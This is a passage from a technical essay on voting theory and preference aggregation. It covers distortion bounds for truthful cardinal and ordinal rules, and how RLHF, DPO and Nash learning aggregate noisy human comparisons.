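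Feige and Tennenholtz discuss the regret this can cause. A person whose last choice wins may wish they had scored both other options at 1, which would have ruled it out. The designer can make this outcome less likely by often electing the person's favourite outright and running the quadratic lottery only some of the time. Honest reporting is still optimal, but the person loses less by lying. The last choice must have some chance of winning under at least some reports, or the person has no strict reason to report their exact utilities.

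There are infinitely many such lotteries. Let $W(a)$ be an honest person's expected utility. For the quadratic lottery, $W(a) = (4+a+a^2)/6$, and its slope, $(1+2a)/6$, is the probability of the second choice. Ehlers and colleagues prove that, for truthful rules in general, an honest person's expected utility is a convex function of their utilities, meaning that its slope never falls, and that the slope gives the probabilities wherever it exists. A designer can therefore build a truthful lottery by starting from a convex function and taking the probabilities from its slope.

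Not every convex function works, though. Ehlers and colleagues give an example in which the second choice wins with probability $a/2$ and the last with probability $1/2 - a/2 + a^2/4$. Reporting $x$ instead of $a$ lowers a person's expected utility by $(a-x)^2/4$, more than in the quadratic lottery. But when $a$ is small, the last choice is more likely to win than the second, so people would lie about which of the two they prefer unless the designer already knew the ranking.

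With more alternatives, honest scores become more expensive. Feige and Tennenholtz extend the quadratic lottery to $m$ alternatives by giving each one between the best and the worst a probability of

$$\frac{m-2+2x}{m(m-1)},$$

where $x$ is its reported utility. The favourite's probability is at most $2/m$. With ten responses to choose from, a person's favourite would win no more than 20% of the time.

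### Truthful rules without a complete list

Truthful rules can use a person's relative scores, but almost never their overall scale. Ehlers and colleagues prove that multiplying all of a person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the outcome of a truthful rule unchanged except in a negligible set of cases. Two people whose utilities differ only in this way rank lotteries identically, so they would choose the same one from any menu unless several tied for best. A truthful rule therefore can't give more influence to raters who say they care more about everything. Putting raters on the unit-range scale loses almost nothing a truthful rule could have used.

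Within those limits, cardinal rules can behave in ways that Gibbard's theorem forbids for ordinal ones. Bhaskar and Ghosh introduce truthful rules called randomized hyperspherical mechanisms, which violate both properties that characterise truthful ordinal rules. These properties are localization, described above, and non-perversity, which means that moving an alternative up a voter's ranking never lowers its probability of being chosen.

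The spherical lottery of Feige and Tennenholtz, which is probably a relative to judge by the name, shows how an honest rule can break both. It gives alternative $y$ the probability

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m(m-1)}} \cdot \frac{u(y)-\bar u}{\sqrt{\sum_{z}(u(z)-\bar u)^2}},$$

where $\bar u$ is the person's average score. Every alternative starts with an equal chance, and the lottery adds or subtracts probability according to how far its score is from the average. The possible lotteries form a sphere. Each person's favourite point on it is the one that lies furthest in the direction of their own utilities, and an honest report selects that point.

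Compare two ballots for four alternatives. The rankings differ only in the order of A and B.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on one ballot | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Probability of winning | 40.9% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| Scores on the other ballot | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Probability of winning | 33.2% | 36.8% | 29.6% | 0.4% |

B moves from second place to first, but its probability falls slightly, while C stays in third place and its probability more than doubles. A truthful ordinal rule could do neither. The spherical lottery can do both because C's score has risen from 0.1 to 0.8, a change that a ranking would not show.

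Gibbard's 1977 theorem fully describes the truthful ordinal rules. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen called the corresponding problem for cardinal rules open, and noted that earlier researchers had found counterexamples to the obvious guesses. Gibbard proved a similar theorem in 1978, but it covers only procedures with a finite number of possible ballots per voter, so it doesn't apply when voters can report any score between 0 and 1. Dutta and colleagues cite a partial answer from 1998 by Salvador Barberà and coauthors, for rules whose probabilities vary smoothly with the scores (technically, are twice continuously differentiable). If such a rule is truthful, it must be a one-voter rule. A truthful rule that weighs several people's scores against one another must therefore have jumps or kinks.

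The general problem was probably still open in September 2025, when Lederer listed several studies of cardinal rules, including Hylland's and those by Dutta, Ehlers and their colleagues, but mentioned no complete characterisation. This is only indirect evidence, since Lederer was working on a different question. Without a complete characterisation, nobody can find the best truthful cardinal rule by checking each type, as Gibbard's theorem allows for ordinal rules. Any limit on what all truthful cardinal rules can achieve has to be derived from the truthfulness condition.

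## How much welfare truthful rules lose

On the unit-sum scale, Bhaskar and Ghosh prove that every truthful rule, however it uses the scores, has a distortion of at least order $\sqrt m$. This means that the distortion grows at least as fast as some fixed multiple of $\sqrt m$ as the number of alternatives, $m$, rises. On the unit-range scale, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove a higher bound, of order $m^{2/3}$, but only for some kinds of truthful rule, and they prove very little about the rest.

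The table gives the distortion of the best truthful rule of each kind, with at least three alternatives and many voters.

| Kind of truthful rule | Unit-sum scale | Unit-range scale |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't use chance | order $mn$ | order $n$ |
| Always elects a unanimous favourite | at least order $m$ | order $m$ |
| Uses only rankings | order $\sqrt{m\log m}$ | order $m^{2/3}$ |
| Uses the scores of one voter drawn by lot | between order $\sqrt m$ and order $\sqrt{m\log m}$ | order $m^{2/3}$ |
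| Any truthful rule | between order $\sqrt m$ and order $\sqrt{m\log m}$ | between 1.06 and order $m^{2/3}$ |

### Dictators and unanimous favourites

A truthful rule that doesn't use chance and can elect any of three or more alternatives is a dictatorship. Suppose ten voters choose among three alternatives on the unit-sum scale. The dictator values each at almost 1/3, and the other nine voters all put their whole utility on the same alternative, which isn't the dictator's favourite. The dictator's favourite wins and yields a welfare of about 1/3, while the other voters' choice would have yielded about 9⅓, or 28 times as much. With $n$ voters and $m$ alternatives, the ratio can get arbitrarily close to $m(n-1)+1$, which is why the table lists the loss as order $mn$.

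On the unit-range scale, the winner is always worth 1 to the dictator, so the ratio can't exceed $n$. A deterministic rule that can elect only one or two of the alternatives is even worse on both scales, because everybody might value those at 0.

Chance helps less if the rule must always elect an alternative that everyone ranks first. A truthful rule that meets this condition is a random dictatorship, which elects the favourite of a randomly chosen voter, so a shared second choice never wins. For example, the voters might form $m-1$ equal groups, each with a different favourite. Everyone values the one remaining alternative almost as much as their favourite, and the rest at zero. On either scale, that alternative has almost $m-1$ times the welfare of any favourite. The distortion is therefore at least about $m-1$, whatever probabilities the rule assigns to the voters.

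### The unit-sum scale

The $\sqrt m$ bound covers every truthful rule and has a short proof. Suppose there are 100 alternatives in ten blocks of ten, and ten voters, one for each block. Each voter values the ten alternatives in their own block at 0.1 each and all others at 0.

The ten blocks share a total probability of 1, so at least one block wins with a probability of 10% or less. Suppose that block's voter now values one alternative in the block, $a$, at 1 and the other nine at 0. This change can't raise the block's total probability, because otherwise a voter with the old utilities, who cares only about that total, would gain by submitting the new ballot. So $a$ wins with a probability of at most 10%.

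But $a$ now has a welfare of 1, and no other alternative has more than 0.1. The expected welfare is at most

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19,$$

and the distortion is at least $1/0.19$, or about 5.3. With $\sqrt m$ blocks of $\sqrt m$ alternatives, the same steps give a distortion of at least $\sqrt m/2$. For a larger electorate, replace each voter with a group of identical voters and change their minds one at a time.

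A voter who cares about one alternative and a voter who likes ten equally well submit very different ballots, so the rule can distinguish them. But a truthful rule can't give the ten alternatives a higher total chance of winning under the first ballot than under the second, because the second voter would then copy the first.

The truthful rule known to come closest to this limit ignores scores and uses only rankings. It is the harmonic rule of Craig Boutilier and coauthors, which Anshelevich and colleagues describe in their survey. The rule tosses a coin to choose between two procedures. One picks an alternative uniformly at random. The other is equivalent to drawing a random voter and electing the alternative in $\ell$th place on that voter's ballot with a probability proportional to $1/\ell$. With three alternatives, these probabilities are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. The rule is truthful because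 a higher place on the ballot always brings a higher probability.

Let $W$ be the welfare of the utilitarian optimum. A voter who ranks the optimum in $\ell$th place values it at no more than $1/\ell$, since $\ell$ alternatives are worth at least that much to the voter and all the utilities add up to 1. So the second procedure elects the optimum with a probability of at least $W/(nH_m)$, where $H_m = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$. The first procedure yields the average welfare, $n/m$. Together,

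$$\mathbb{E}[\text{welfare}] \;\ge\; \frac12\cdot\frac{W^2}{nH_m} + \frac12\cdot\frac{n}{m} \;\ge\; \frac{W}{\sqrt{mH_m}}.$$

The last step uses the fact that the average of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product. Since $H_m$ grows like $\log m$, the distortion is at most of order $\sqrt{m\log m}$. For 100 alternatives, the upper bound is about 23 and the lower bound is 5.3, while picking at random can give a distortion as high as 100.

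Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh (2018), in *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Multi-Winner Elections*, prove that no truthful rule based on rankings improves on the guarantee of order $\sqrt{m\log m}$ by more than a constant factor, and that only rules built on the harmonic scores reach it. Whether using scores would help is not settled, but the gap between the upper and lower bounds limits any improvement to a factor of order $\sqrt{\log m}$, and $\sqrt{\log m}$ is below 4 even for a million alternatives. Bhaskar and Ghosh's hyperspherical rules use scores in ways no ranking-based rule could, but their guarantee is also of order $\sqrt{m\log m}$.

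### A popular alternative in eleventh place

For the unit-range scale, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen construct a single set of ballots on which many truthful rules do badly. With 1,001 alternatives, the construction needs 1,100 voters. One alternative is X, and the other 1,000 form 100 blocks of ten.

| Voters | Worth about 1 | Worth about 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 voters, one for each alternative except X | their own alternative | everything else, with X last |
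| 100 voters, one for each block | the ten alternatives in their block, then X in eleventh place | everything else |

X has a welfare of about 100, because 100 voters like it almost as much as their favourite. Every other alternative has a welfare of about 2, from its own supporter and one of the block voters, so a good rule should elect X.

Consider a rule that draws a voter at random and looks only at that voter's ballot. We can assume that it treats all alternatives alike, since a designer can shuffle their names at random before applying the rule, and this never makes the worst case worse. Under such a rule, an alternative can't be likelier to win than one that the drawn voter ranks above it. If it were, the voter would swap the two on the ballot. So X, with ten alternatives above it on a block voter's ballot, wins with a probability of at most 1/11 if the rule draws that voter. On the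 other 1,000 ballots X is last, and its probability is at most 1/1001. Overall, X wins with a probability of at most

$$\frac{100}{1100}\cdot\frac{1}{11} + \frac{1000}{1100}\cdot\frac{1}{1001} \;\approx\; 0.0092.$$

Expected welfare is then at most about $0.0092 \times 100 + 0.9908 \times 2 \approx 2.9$, and the distortion is at least about 34.

Two-alternative rules do no better. If the pair is random, it includes X with probability 2/1001. By Gibbard's theorem, every truthful rule that uses only rankings is a mixture of one-voter and two-alternative rules, so the bound holds for all such rules.

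The argument also applies to one-voter rules that use scores. A block voter's scores show that X is nearly perfect but that ten other alternatives are very slightly better, and the rule cannot favor X over them and remain truthful. The information that would identify X is spread over 100 ballots, and a one-voter rule never combines ballots.

The exponent 2/3 comes from a trade-off in how many block voters to include. Suppose there are $g$ of them, with $k$ alternatives in each block. X then has a welfare of about $g$ against 2 for the others, so electing something else secures a share of about $2/g$ of the possible welfare. The blocks mustn't overlap, or the alternatives in them would gain welfare too, which limits $k$ to about $m/g$. X wins with a probability of about

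$$\frac{g}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{k} \;\approx\; \frac{g^2}{m^2}.$$

More block voters make $2/g$ smaller but $g^2/m^2$ larger. When $g$ is about $m^{2/3}$, both terms are of order $m^{-2/3}$. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove more generally that, for suitable numbers of voters, the distortion is at least $m^{2/3}/5$ whenever there are at least 20 alternatives. Their bound for 1,001 alternatives is therefore about 20, and the direct calculation above gives a slightly stronger bound.

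### A rule that matches the bound

Lee (2019), in *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes*, found a truthful rule whose distortion is of the same order, $m^{2/3}$. The rule picks a voter at random and uses only that voter's ranking. Half the time it elects the voter's favourite, and otherwise it elects one of the voter's top $\lfloor m^{1/3} \rfloor$ alternatives at random.

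*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) describes a variant that is easier to analyse. Half the time, it picks a random alternative instead of a voter's favourite. Here $k is the length of the top list, $W$ is again the welfare of the optimum, and a supporter is a voter whose list includes the optimum.

Suppose supporters contribute at least half of $W$. No voter contributes more than 1, so there are at least $W/2$ supporters, and the rule elects the optimum with a probability of at least $W/(4nk)$. Picking at random half the time adds at least $n/(2m)$, because each voter gives some alternative a 1. Expected welfare is therefore at least

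$$\frac{W^2}{4nk} + \frac{n}{2m} \;\ge\; \frac{W}{\sqrt{2km}}.$$

The other voters do not have the optimum on their lists, so each of them likes all $k$ alternatives on their list at least as much as the optimum. If these voters contribute more than half of $W$, the utilities of all voters for all alternatives add up to at least $kW/2$. Picking an alternative at random gives an expected welfare of $1/m$ of that total. Doing this half the time therefore contributes at least $kW/(4m)$ to expected welfare.

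A longer list lowers the first guarantee and raises the second. With $k = m^{1/3}$, both guarantees are of order $W/m^{2/3}$, and the distortion is at most $4m^{2/3}$, ignoring rounding. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's own rule used a list of $m^{1/2}$ alternatives and guaranteed only a distortion of order $m^{3/4}$.

With 1,001 alternatives, Lee's list has ten places, so on the bad ballots X just misses the list and never wins. The distortion is about 50. A list of eleven would reduce the distortion to about 42 on those ballots, but making the blocks in the construction slightly larger would push X off the list again.

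### Rules that combine several people's scores

The $m^{2/3}$ bound is tight for ordinal rules and for one-voter rules drawn by lot, but it remains unproved for rules that weigh several people's scores against one another. Lee concludes that no truthful rule can improve on order $m^{2/3}$, but this relies on the assumption that every truthful rule is ordinal. The quadratic lottery is a counterexample to that assumption, because it is truthful and uses scores.

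For truthful rules in general, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove only that none can guarantee 94% of the best possible welfare, so every such rule has a distortion above 1.06. Their proof uses three voters.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Social welfare | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |

A rule that guaranteed 94% would need a welfare of at least 2.162 here, so A would have to win at least 54% of the time. Voter 1's expected utility would then be at most $0.54 \times 0.7 + 0.46 \times 1 = 0.838$.

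Now suppose Voter 1 falsely lowers A's score to almost 0. On the reported scores B is the optimum, with a total of 2, and A's total falls to 1.6. The rule has to secure 94% of 2, or 1.88. If the alternatives now win with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$, then

$$1.6\,p_A + 2\,p_B + p_C \;\ge\; 1.88.$$

Voter 1's true expected utility from the lie is $0.7p_A + p_B$. Subtracting it from the left-hand side leaves $0.9p_A + p_B + p_C$, which is at most 1. The lie therefore gives Voter 1 at least 0.88, more than the 0.838 from honesty, so the rule isn't truthful. Adding alternatives that everyone values at almost 0 extends the result to any larger $m$.

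The figure of 1.06 is far below 34. If a voter can value two alternatives exactly equally, creating a tie, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen have a bound that grows very slowly with $m$. They derive it from the problem of assigning one item to each of $n$ people, where no truthful method can guarantee more than order $1/\sqrt n$ of the best total utility. Each possible allocation of the items becomes an alternative in an election. Ties arise because a person who cares only about their own item is indifferent between all the allocations that give them the same item.

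But there are so many allocations that the construction needs at least 100,000 alternatives for ten people. As a function of the number of alternatives $m$, the bound is only of order $\log m/\log\log m$. For a million alternatives, that expression is about 5, while $m^{2/3}$ is 10,000. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen couldn't adapt the proof to voters who value no two alternatives equally.

Existing theorems limit what a better rule could look like. It can't vary smoothly with the scores, because smooth truthful rules fall under the $m^{2/3}$ bound by the 1998 result of Barberà and coauthors. Ehlers and colleagues prove that a truthful rule must be ordinal if it satisfies a condition stronger than ordinary continuity. Ordinary continuity isn't enough, because the quadratic lottery's probabilities change continuously with the scores. A better rule would also sometimes have to pass over a unanimous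 favourite. These results don't rule out such a rule, and the hyperspherical rules show that truthful cardinal rules need not resemble ordinal ones.

The gap still seems to be open. The January 2024 version of Ebadian and colleagues' paper lists $m^{2/3}$ as the best possible order for truthful rules on the unit-range scale, but voting rules in that paper take only rankings as input. A related problem is to match people to items while trying to keep the total distance between them small. *Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching* (2026) presents the first lower bound for that problem that uses truthfulness and covers methods that use chance, but the bound doesn't apply to voting.

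### Three alternatives

When there are only a few alternatives, orders of growth are less informative than actual numbers. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen calculate the numbers for three alternatives on the unit-range scale with many voters.

| Truthful rule | Distortion |
|---|---|
| Random alternative | 3 |
| Random voter's favourite | 2 |
| Majority vote between two random alternatives | 2 |
| Best one-voter rule that uses only rankings, drawn by lot | 1.64 |
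| Quadratic lottery for a random voter | 1.62 |
| Best rule that uses only rankings | between 1.56 and 1.62 |
| Quadratic lottery 71% of the time, random voter's favourite 29% | below 1.52 |

The best ordinal rule guarantees between 0.616 and 0.641 of the best possible welfare, and the last rule in the table guarantees more than 0.660. So a truthful rule can guarantee more welfare by using scores, at least with three alternatives. An ordinal rule has to treat a second choice worth 0.99 the same as one worth 0.01, but the quadratic lottery doesn't.

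The ordinal rule that guarantees 0.616 is a mixture too. It elects a random voter's favourite 47.6% of the time and one of a random voter's top two 46.7% of the time, and otherwise holds a majority vote between two random alternatives. To show that no ordinal truthful rule can exceed 0.641, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen used a computer to search for difficult sets of ballots and settled on five, each for 23,000 voters. A rule that does well on some of these sets does badly on another.

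Some truthful rules choose at random among rules that each depend on only one voter's ballot. Even if they use scores, their distortion is at least 4/3. In one example, two voters both value A at almost 1. One values B at 1 and C at 0, and the other values C at 1 and B at 0. Total welfare is about 2 if A wins and 1 if B or C wins. But A is second on both ballots, so a truthful rule of this kind that treats alternatives alike picks A at most half the time. Expected welfare is then at most about 1.5, which makes the distortion at least about 4/3.

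All these figures are worst cases. For the ten raters judging the answer about household medicines, the last rule in the table has an expected welfare of about 7.39, compared with an optimum of 9.4, a ratio of 1.27.

### What the scale changes

With two alternatives, whether a truthful rule must lose welfare depends only on the scale. Every truthful rule is then ordinal, because voters will submit whatever scores make their preferred alternative most likely to win. On the unit-range scale, a majority vote is truthful and optimal, so the distortion is 1. On the unit-sum scale, Bhaskar and colleagues show that the best truthful rule has a distortion of 1.5.

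The earlier example of a tied vote, in which half the voters have a slight preference and the other half a strong one, shows where the 1.5 comes from. The two alternatives are worth about 1/4 and 3/4 per voter. The rule can't tell which half feels strongly, so its safest choice is a coin toss, which yields 1/2 on average, and the better alternative is worth about 1.5 times that. If the same voters' welfare is measured on the unit-range scale, the slight preferences count as 1 against 0 like all the others, so the two alternatives have equal welfare and a coin toss loses nothing.

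With many alternatives, the comparison reverses. For truthful ordinal rules, the distortion is of order $m^{2/3}$ on the unit-range scale and only $\sqrt{m\log m}$ on the unit-sum scale. Bhaskar and colleagues give the intuitive reason that some voters on the unit-range scale have much more total utility than others. In the bad example, a block voter has a total of about 11 and a voter with a single favourite about 1. To maximise welfare, a rule would have to give more weight to voters with high totals. A truthful rule can't do this, because its worst-case guarantee is never better than that of the best truthful rule that treats all voters equally.

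Converting the bad example to the unit-sum scale reduces its distortion from 34 to about 8, even though X still wins less than 1% of the time. Each block voter now has to divide one unit of utility among eleven alternatives, so X gets about 0.09 from each of them and has a welfare of 9.1. The other alternatives have a welfare of about 1.09 each.

A designer who isn't sure which scale is appropriate can use the harmonic rule. On the unit-sum scale, no truthful ordinal rule has distortion of lower order than this rule. Ebadian and colleagues show that on the unit-range scale, the harmonic rule's distortion is of order $m^{2/3}\log^{1/3} m$, which is slightly worse than that of Lee's rule.

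Truthful rules can lose nearly all welfare when utilities have no common scale. Gölz and colleagues allow utilities to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, without requiring that each person's utilities span the whole range or add up to 1. Lee proves that under these assumptions the distortion of an ordinal rule is at least about $m$.

The same is true of rules that use scores, by an argument like the one for $\sqrt m$. Take 100 voters and 100 alternatives. Each voter has a different favourite, worth 0.001 to them, and values everything else at 0. Some alternative wins with a probability of at most 1%. Let its one supporter now value it at 1 instead of 0.001. Its probability can't rise, or the supporter would have exaggerated in the first place. The optimum has a welfare of 1, and the expected welfare is at most

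$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.001 \approx 0.011.$$

This is a distortion of about 91, and it approaches 100 as the weak preferences get weaker. Picking one of the 100 alternatives at random, without looking at any ballots, never has a distortion above 100.

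## The loss when honest raters only compare responses

A truthful rule loses welfare because it has to give people a reason to be honest. A reward model trained on comparisons can lose welfare even if every rater is honest, because comparisons show which response a rater prefers but not by how much. The table separates these two losses and gives the lowest distortion that rules using chance can achieve.

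| Scale and ballots | Honest voters | Rule must be truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-sum, scores | 1 | between order $\sqrt m$ and order $\sqrt{m\log m}$ |
| Unit-sum, rankings only | order $\sqrt m$ | order $\sqrt{m\log m}$ |
| Unit-range, scores | 1 | between 1.06 and order $m^{2/3}$ |
| Unit-range, rankings only | order $\sqrt m$ | order $m^{2/3}$ |

For rules that use scores, the whole loss comes from requiring truthfulness. With rankings on the unit-sum scale, the distortion is already of order $\sqrt m$ when everyone is honest, and truthfulness adds only a factor of order $\sqrt{\log m}$. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore conclude that truthfulness comes "nearly for free" for ordinal rules. It adds little because most of the welfare it could take away is already lost when voters submit rankings instead of scores. On the unit-range scale, truthfulness increases an ordinal rule's distortion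 by a larger factor, of order $m^{1/6}$, which is 10 for a million alternatives.

### The best use of honest rankings

Craig Boutilier and coauthors proved the lower limit of order $\sqrt m$ on distortion for rankings on the unit-sum scale. To see why, suppose 100 voters choose among 100 alternatives and form ten groups of ten, each with a different favourite. At least one group's favourite wins with a probability of 10% or less. That group may value its favourite at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 90 voters value every alternative at about 0.01. That favourite then has a welfare of 10.9 and every other alternative has 0.9. Expected welfare is at most 1.9, so the distortion is at least 5.7. The rule can't avoid this by favouring the group with the strong preference, because the rankings would be the same whichever group had it.

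Ebadian and colleagues found the first rule that matches this limit up to a constant factor. It begins by choosing a committee of $k$ alternatives instead of a single winner. A committee is stable if, for every alternative outside it, fewer than $n/k$ voters prefer that alternative to all the members. Some sets of rankings have no stable committee, but Cheng and coauthors proved in 2020 that there is always a stable lottery. This lottery picks a committee at random so that the condition holds on average for every alternative.

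The proof treats choosing a committee as a game between a designer and an opponent who draws a challenger from some probability distribution. If the designer draws $k$ committee members from the same distribution, a voter prefers the challenger to the whole committee only when it is the best of the $k+1$ draws. By symmetry, the chance of this is at most $1/(k+1)$. The designer can meet this bound against any distribution, so by the minimax theorem some single lottery over committees meets it against every challenger.

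Ebadian and colleagues' rule uses committees of $\sqrt m$ alternatives. Half the time it draws a committee from the stable lottery and elects a random member, and otherwise it elects a random alternative from the full list. Let $W$ be the welfare of the utilitarian optimum. Most voters like some committee member at least as much as the optimum, so the committee as a whole gives them at least as much utility as the optimum would. The exceptions number fewer than $n/\sqrt m$ on average, and each contributes at most 1 to $W$. The members' combined welfare is therefore at least $W - n/\sqrt m$ on average, and a random member has $1/\sqrt m$ of that. A random alternative from the full list has an average welfare of at least $n/m$. Together,

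$$\mathbb{E}[\text{welfare}] \;\ge\; \frac12\cdot\frac{W - n/\sqrt m}{\sqrt m} + \frac12\cdot\frac nm \;=\; \frac{W}{2\sqrt m}.$$

The distortion is at most $2\sqrt m$ for $m$ alternatives, or 20 for 100 alternatives. The argument requires only that no utility exceeds 1 and that each voter's utilities add up to at least 1, so the bound holds on both scales. The rule can't be truthful, since truthful ordinal rules have a distortion of higher order on either scale.

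### Why pooled comparisons count wins

Standard RLHF uses comparisons much more simply. If all pairs are equally common, it ranks responses by their Borda count. This is because the Bradley-Terry model, at its best fit, predicts as many wins for each response as the response actually had. A higher reward means more predicted wins, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information matters a great deal to the low-income minority. If everyone always picks the response they prefer, responses that mention the grants lose most comparisons and the chatbot learns to leave the information out, even though including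 it has higher average utility.

They also show that a response's Borda count is its average percentile rank across raters, where the percentile rank is the share of responses a rater likes less. A response that a rater loves gets no more credit than one the rater finds slightly better than the rest. This protects the majority from a few people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a possible advantage, but it also hides the needs of the low-income students.

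Ranking responses by how many comparisons they win gives the correct order by average utility if raters' deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every response and are independent of one another. Otherwise, the ranking can be wrong even when a majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the correct order from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

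Their experiment used data from Anthropic in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a chatbot give harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher in 4% of cases, and one trained only on the helpfulness data did so in 52%. The model trained on both halves did so in 25%, because its data didn't show which standard a rater had applied and it blended the two.

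Anshelevich and colleagues report that Borda's distortion is infinite in the worst case. Suppose three raters compare four responses, P, Q, R and S. Each rater values a different one of P, Q and R at 1 and everything else at 0, so S is worthless to all of them. They break ties in the following way.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | P | S | Q | R |
| Rater 2 | Q | S | R | P |
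| Rater 3 | R | S | P | Q |

S wins six of its nine comparisons and each of the others wins four, so Borda picks the one response that nobody values.

### What noisy answers reveal

This example depends on raters choosing S every time they are indifferent between it and another response. If they tossed a coin instead, S would win half of those comparisons, lose to each rater's favourite, and come last. Random answers can therefore show how much people care, even when the developer pools them.

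Gölz and colleagues build their model on this idea. Each rater has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley-Terry formula, which multiplies the gap between two utilities by a number $\beta$ that measures how sharply choices respond to that gap. When $\beta$ is near 0, raters choose almost at random, and when it is very large, they nearly always choose what they prefer.

In the college example, suppose 80% of users value the grant information at 0.5 and the alternative at 0.6, while the other 20% value them at 1 and 0. Average utility is 0.6 for the grant information and 0.48 for the alternative.

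| Sharpness $\beta$ | High-income users choose the alternative | Low-income users choose the grant information | Grant information's share of all wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 62% | 99% | 50.1% |
| 10 | 73% | over 99.9% | 41.5% |
| No noise | 100% | 100% | 20% |

With $\beta = 1$ the grant information wins, although four users in five prefer the alternative. Their preference is so slight that they choose almost at random, so their votes nearly cancel out. As $\beta$ rises and choices become less random, slight preferences count for more, while strong ones already count for almost as much as they can.

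With enough answers from each rater, a developer could estimate everyone's utilities separately. Gölz and colleagues consider a harder case, in which the developer has unlimited data but each rater makes only $s$ comparisons, possibly just one.

Some loss is unavoidable because the Bradley-Terry curve isn't a straight line. Call the chance of choosing the better response minus the chance of choosing the worse one the margin. For small differences in utility, the margin grows by $\beta/2$ per unit of utility. For the largest possible difference, which is 1, the margin is only $(1-e^{-\beta})/(1+e^{-\beta})$. Per unit of utility, slight preferences can therefore count more than strong ones by a factor of up to

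$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

Gölz and colleagues prove that, when there are many possible responses and each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below $D(\beta)$, which is 1.08 for $\beta = 1$ and 5 for $\beta = 10$. They suggest a $\beta$ of about 4.6, at which a rater picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time. $D(\beta)$ is then about 2.34.

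The proof uses a small minority who value one response at 1 and the rest at 0. The majority value that response at 0 and the rest at a small amount, say 0.01. With $\beta = 4.6$ and a minority of 2.3%, the minority's strong preferences balance the majority's weak ones, and every pair of responses splits 50–50. The minority's favorite has an average utility of 0.023, compared with 0.0098 for each of the others. But the data look the same whichever response is the minority's favorite, so a developer can only guess which response has the highest average utility.

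If each rater makes two or more comparisons, a method could in principle find the special response by looking at which comparisons come from the same rater. The limit still applies to any method, such as RLHF's Borda rule, that gives a probability of at most $1/m$ to a response that loses to every other one head-to-head.

The limit doesn't grow with $m$, whereas with noiseless rankings even the best rule has a distortion of order $m$ on Gölz and colleagues' scale. Their lower figures depend on raters' mistakes following the formula. Very careful raters would have a large $\beta$, and the guarantee disappears as $\beta$ grows.

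### Standard training and Nash learning

Gölz and colleagues compare standard RLHF, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Nash learning from human feedback. DPO fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but in their analysis it produces the same policy as RLHF. Nash learning looks for a policy that no other policy beats in comparisons on average. For a single prompt with no limit on drift, this is a voting rule called maximal lotteries.

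| Method | Distortion without a limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | at least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$, at most $D(\beta)^2$ | can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |
| Nash learning | $D(\beta)$ | $D(\beta)$ |

With $\beta$ at 4.6 and no limit on drift, the guarantee for RLHF is about 5.5, against 2.34 for Nash learning. Nash learning's guarantee has a short proof. Let $\pi$ be its policy, $\pi^*$ the policy with the highest average utility, and $U$ the average utility of a policy. Since no policy beats $\pi$, its average margin against $\pi^*$ is at least 0. The two slopes of the Bradley-Terry curve limit how large that margin can be, so

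$$0 \;\le\; \text{margin} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,U(\pi) - \frac{1-e^{-\beta}}{1+e^{-\beta}}\,U(\pi^*).$$

Rearranging gives $U(\pi^*)/U(\pi) \le D(\beta)$. If the trained policy has to stay close to the starting model, the same proof works with $\pi^*$ as the best policy within that limit.

RLHF has no such protection because it fits a single reward per response to all the comparisons. Suppose $\beta$ is 10 and there are three responses. Out of 10,000 raters, 9,998 value P at 0.1, Q at 0 and R at 1. The other two value Q at 1 and both P and R at 0. P and Q nearly always lose to R, but because of those two raters, Q beats R slightly more often than P does (0.0245% of the time, compared with 0.0223%). If R appears in the comparisons about 100,000 times as often as P or Q, these rare wins determine the fitted rewards, and Q gets a higher reward than P.

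This would do no harm if training could move the model to R, which has the highest reward. But suppose the starting model hardly ever produces R, and the limit on drift lets training shift probability only between P and Q. RLHF then shifts probability to Q, which has an average utility of 0.0002, instead of P, which has an average utility of 0.1, about 500 times as high. Gölz and colleagues also show that RLHF's distortion can be unbounded for a fixed $\beta$ if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in a pair independently.

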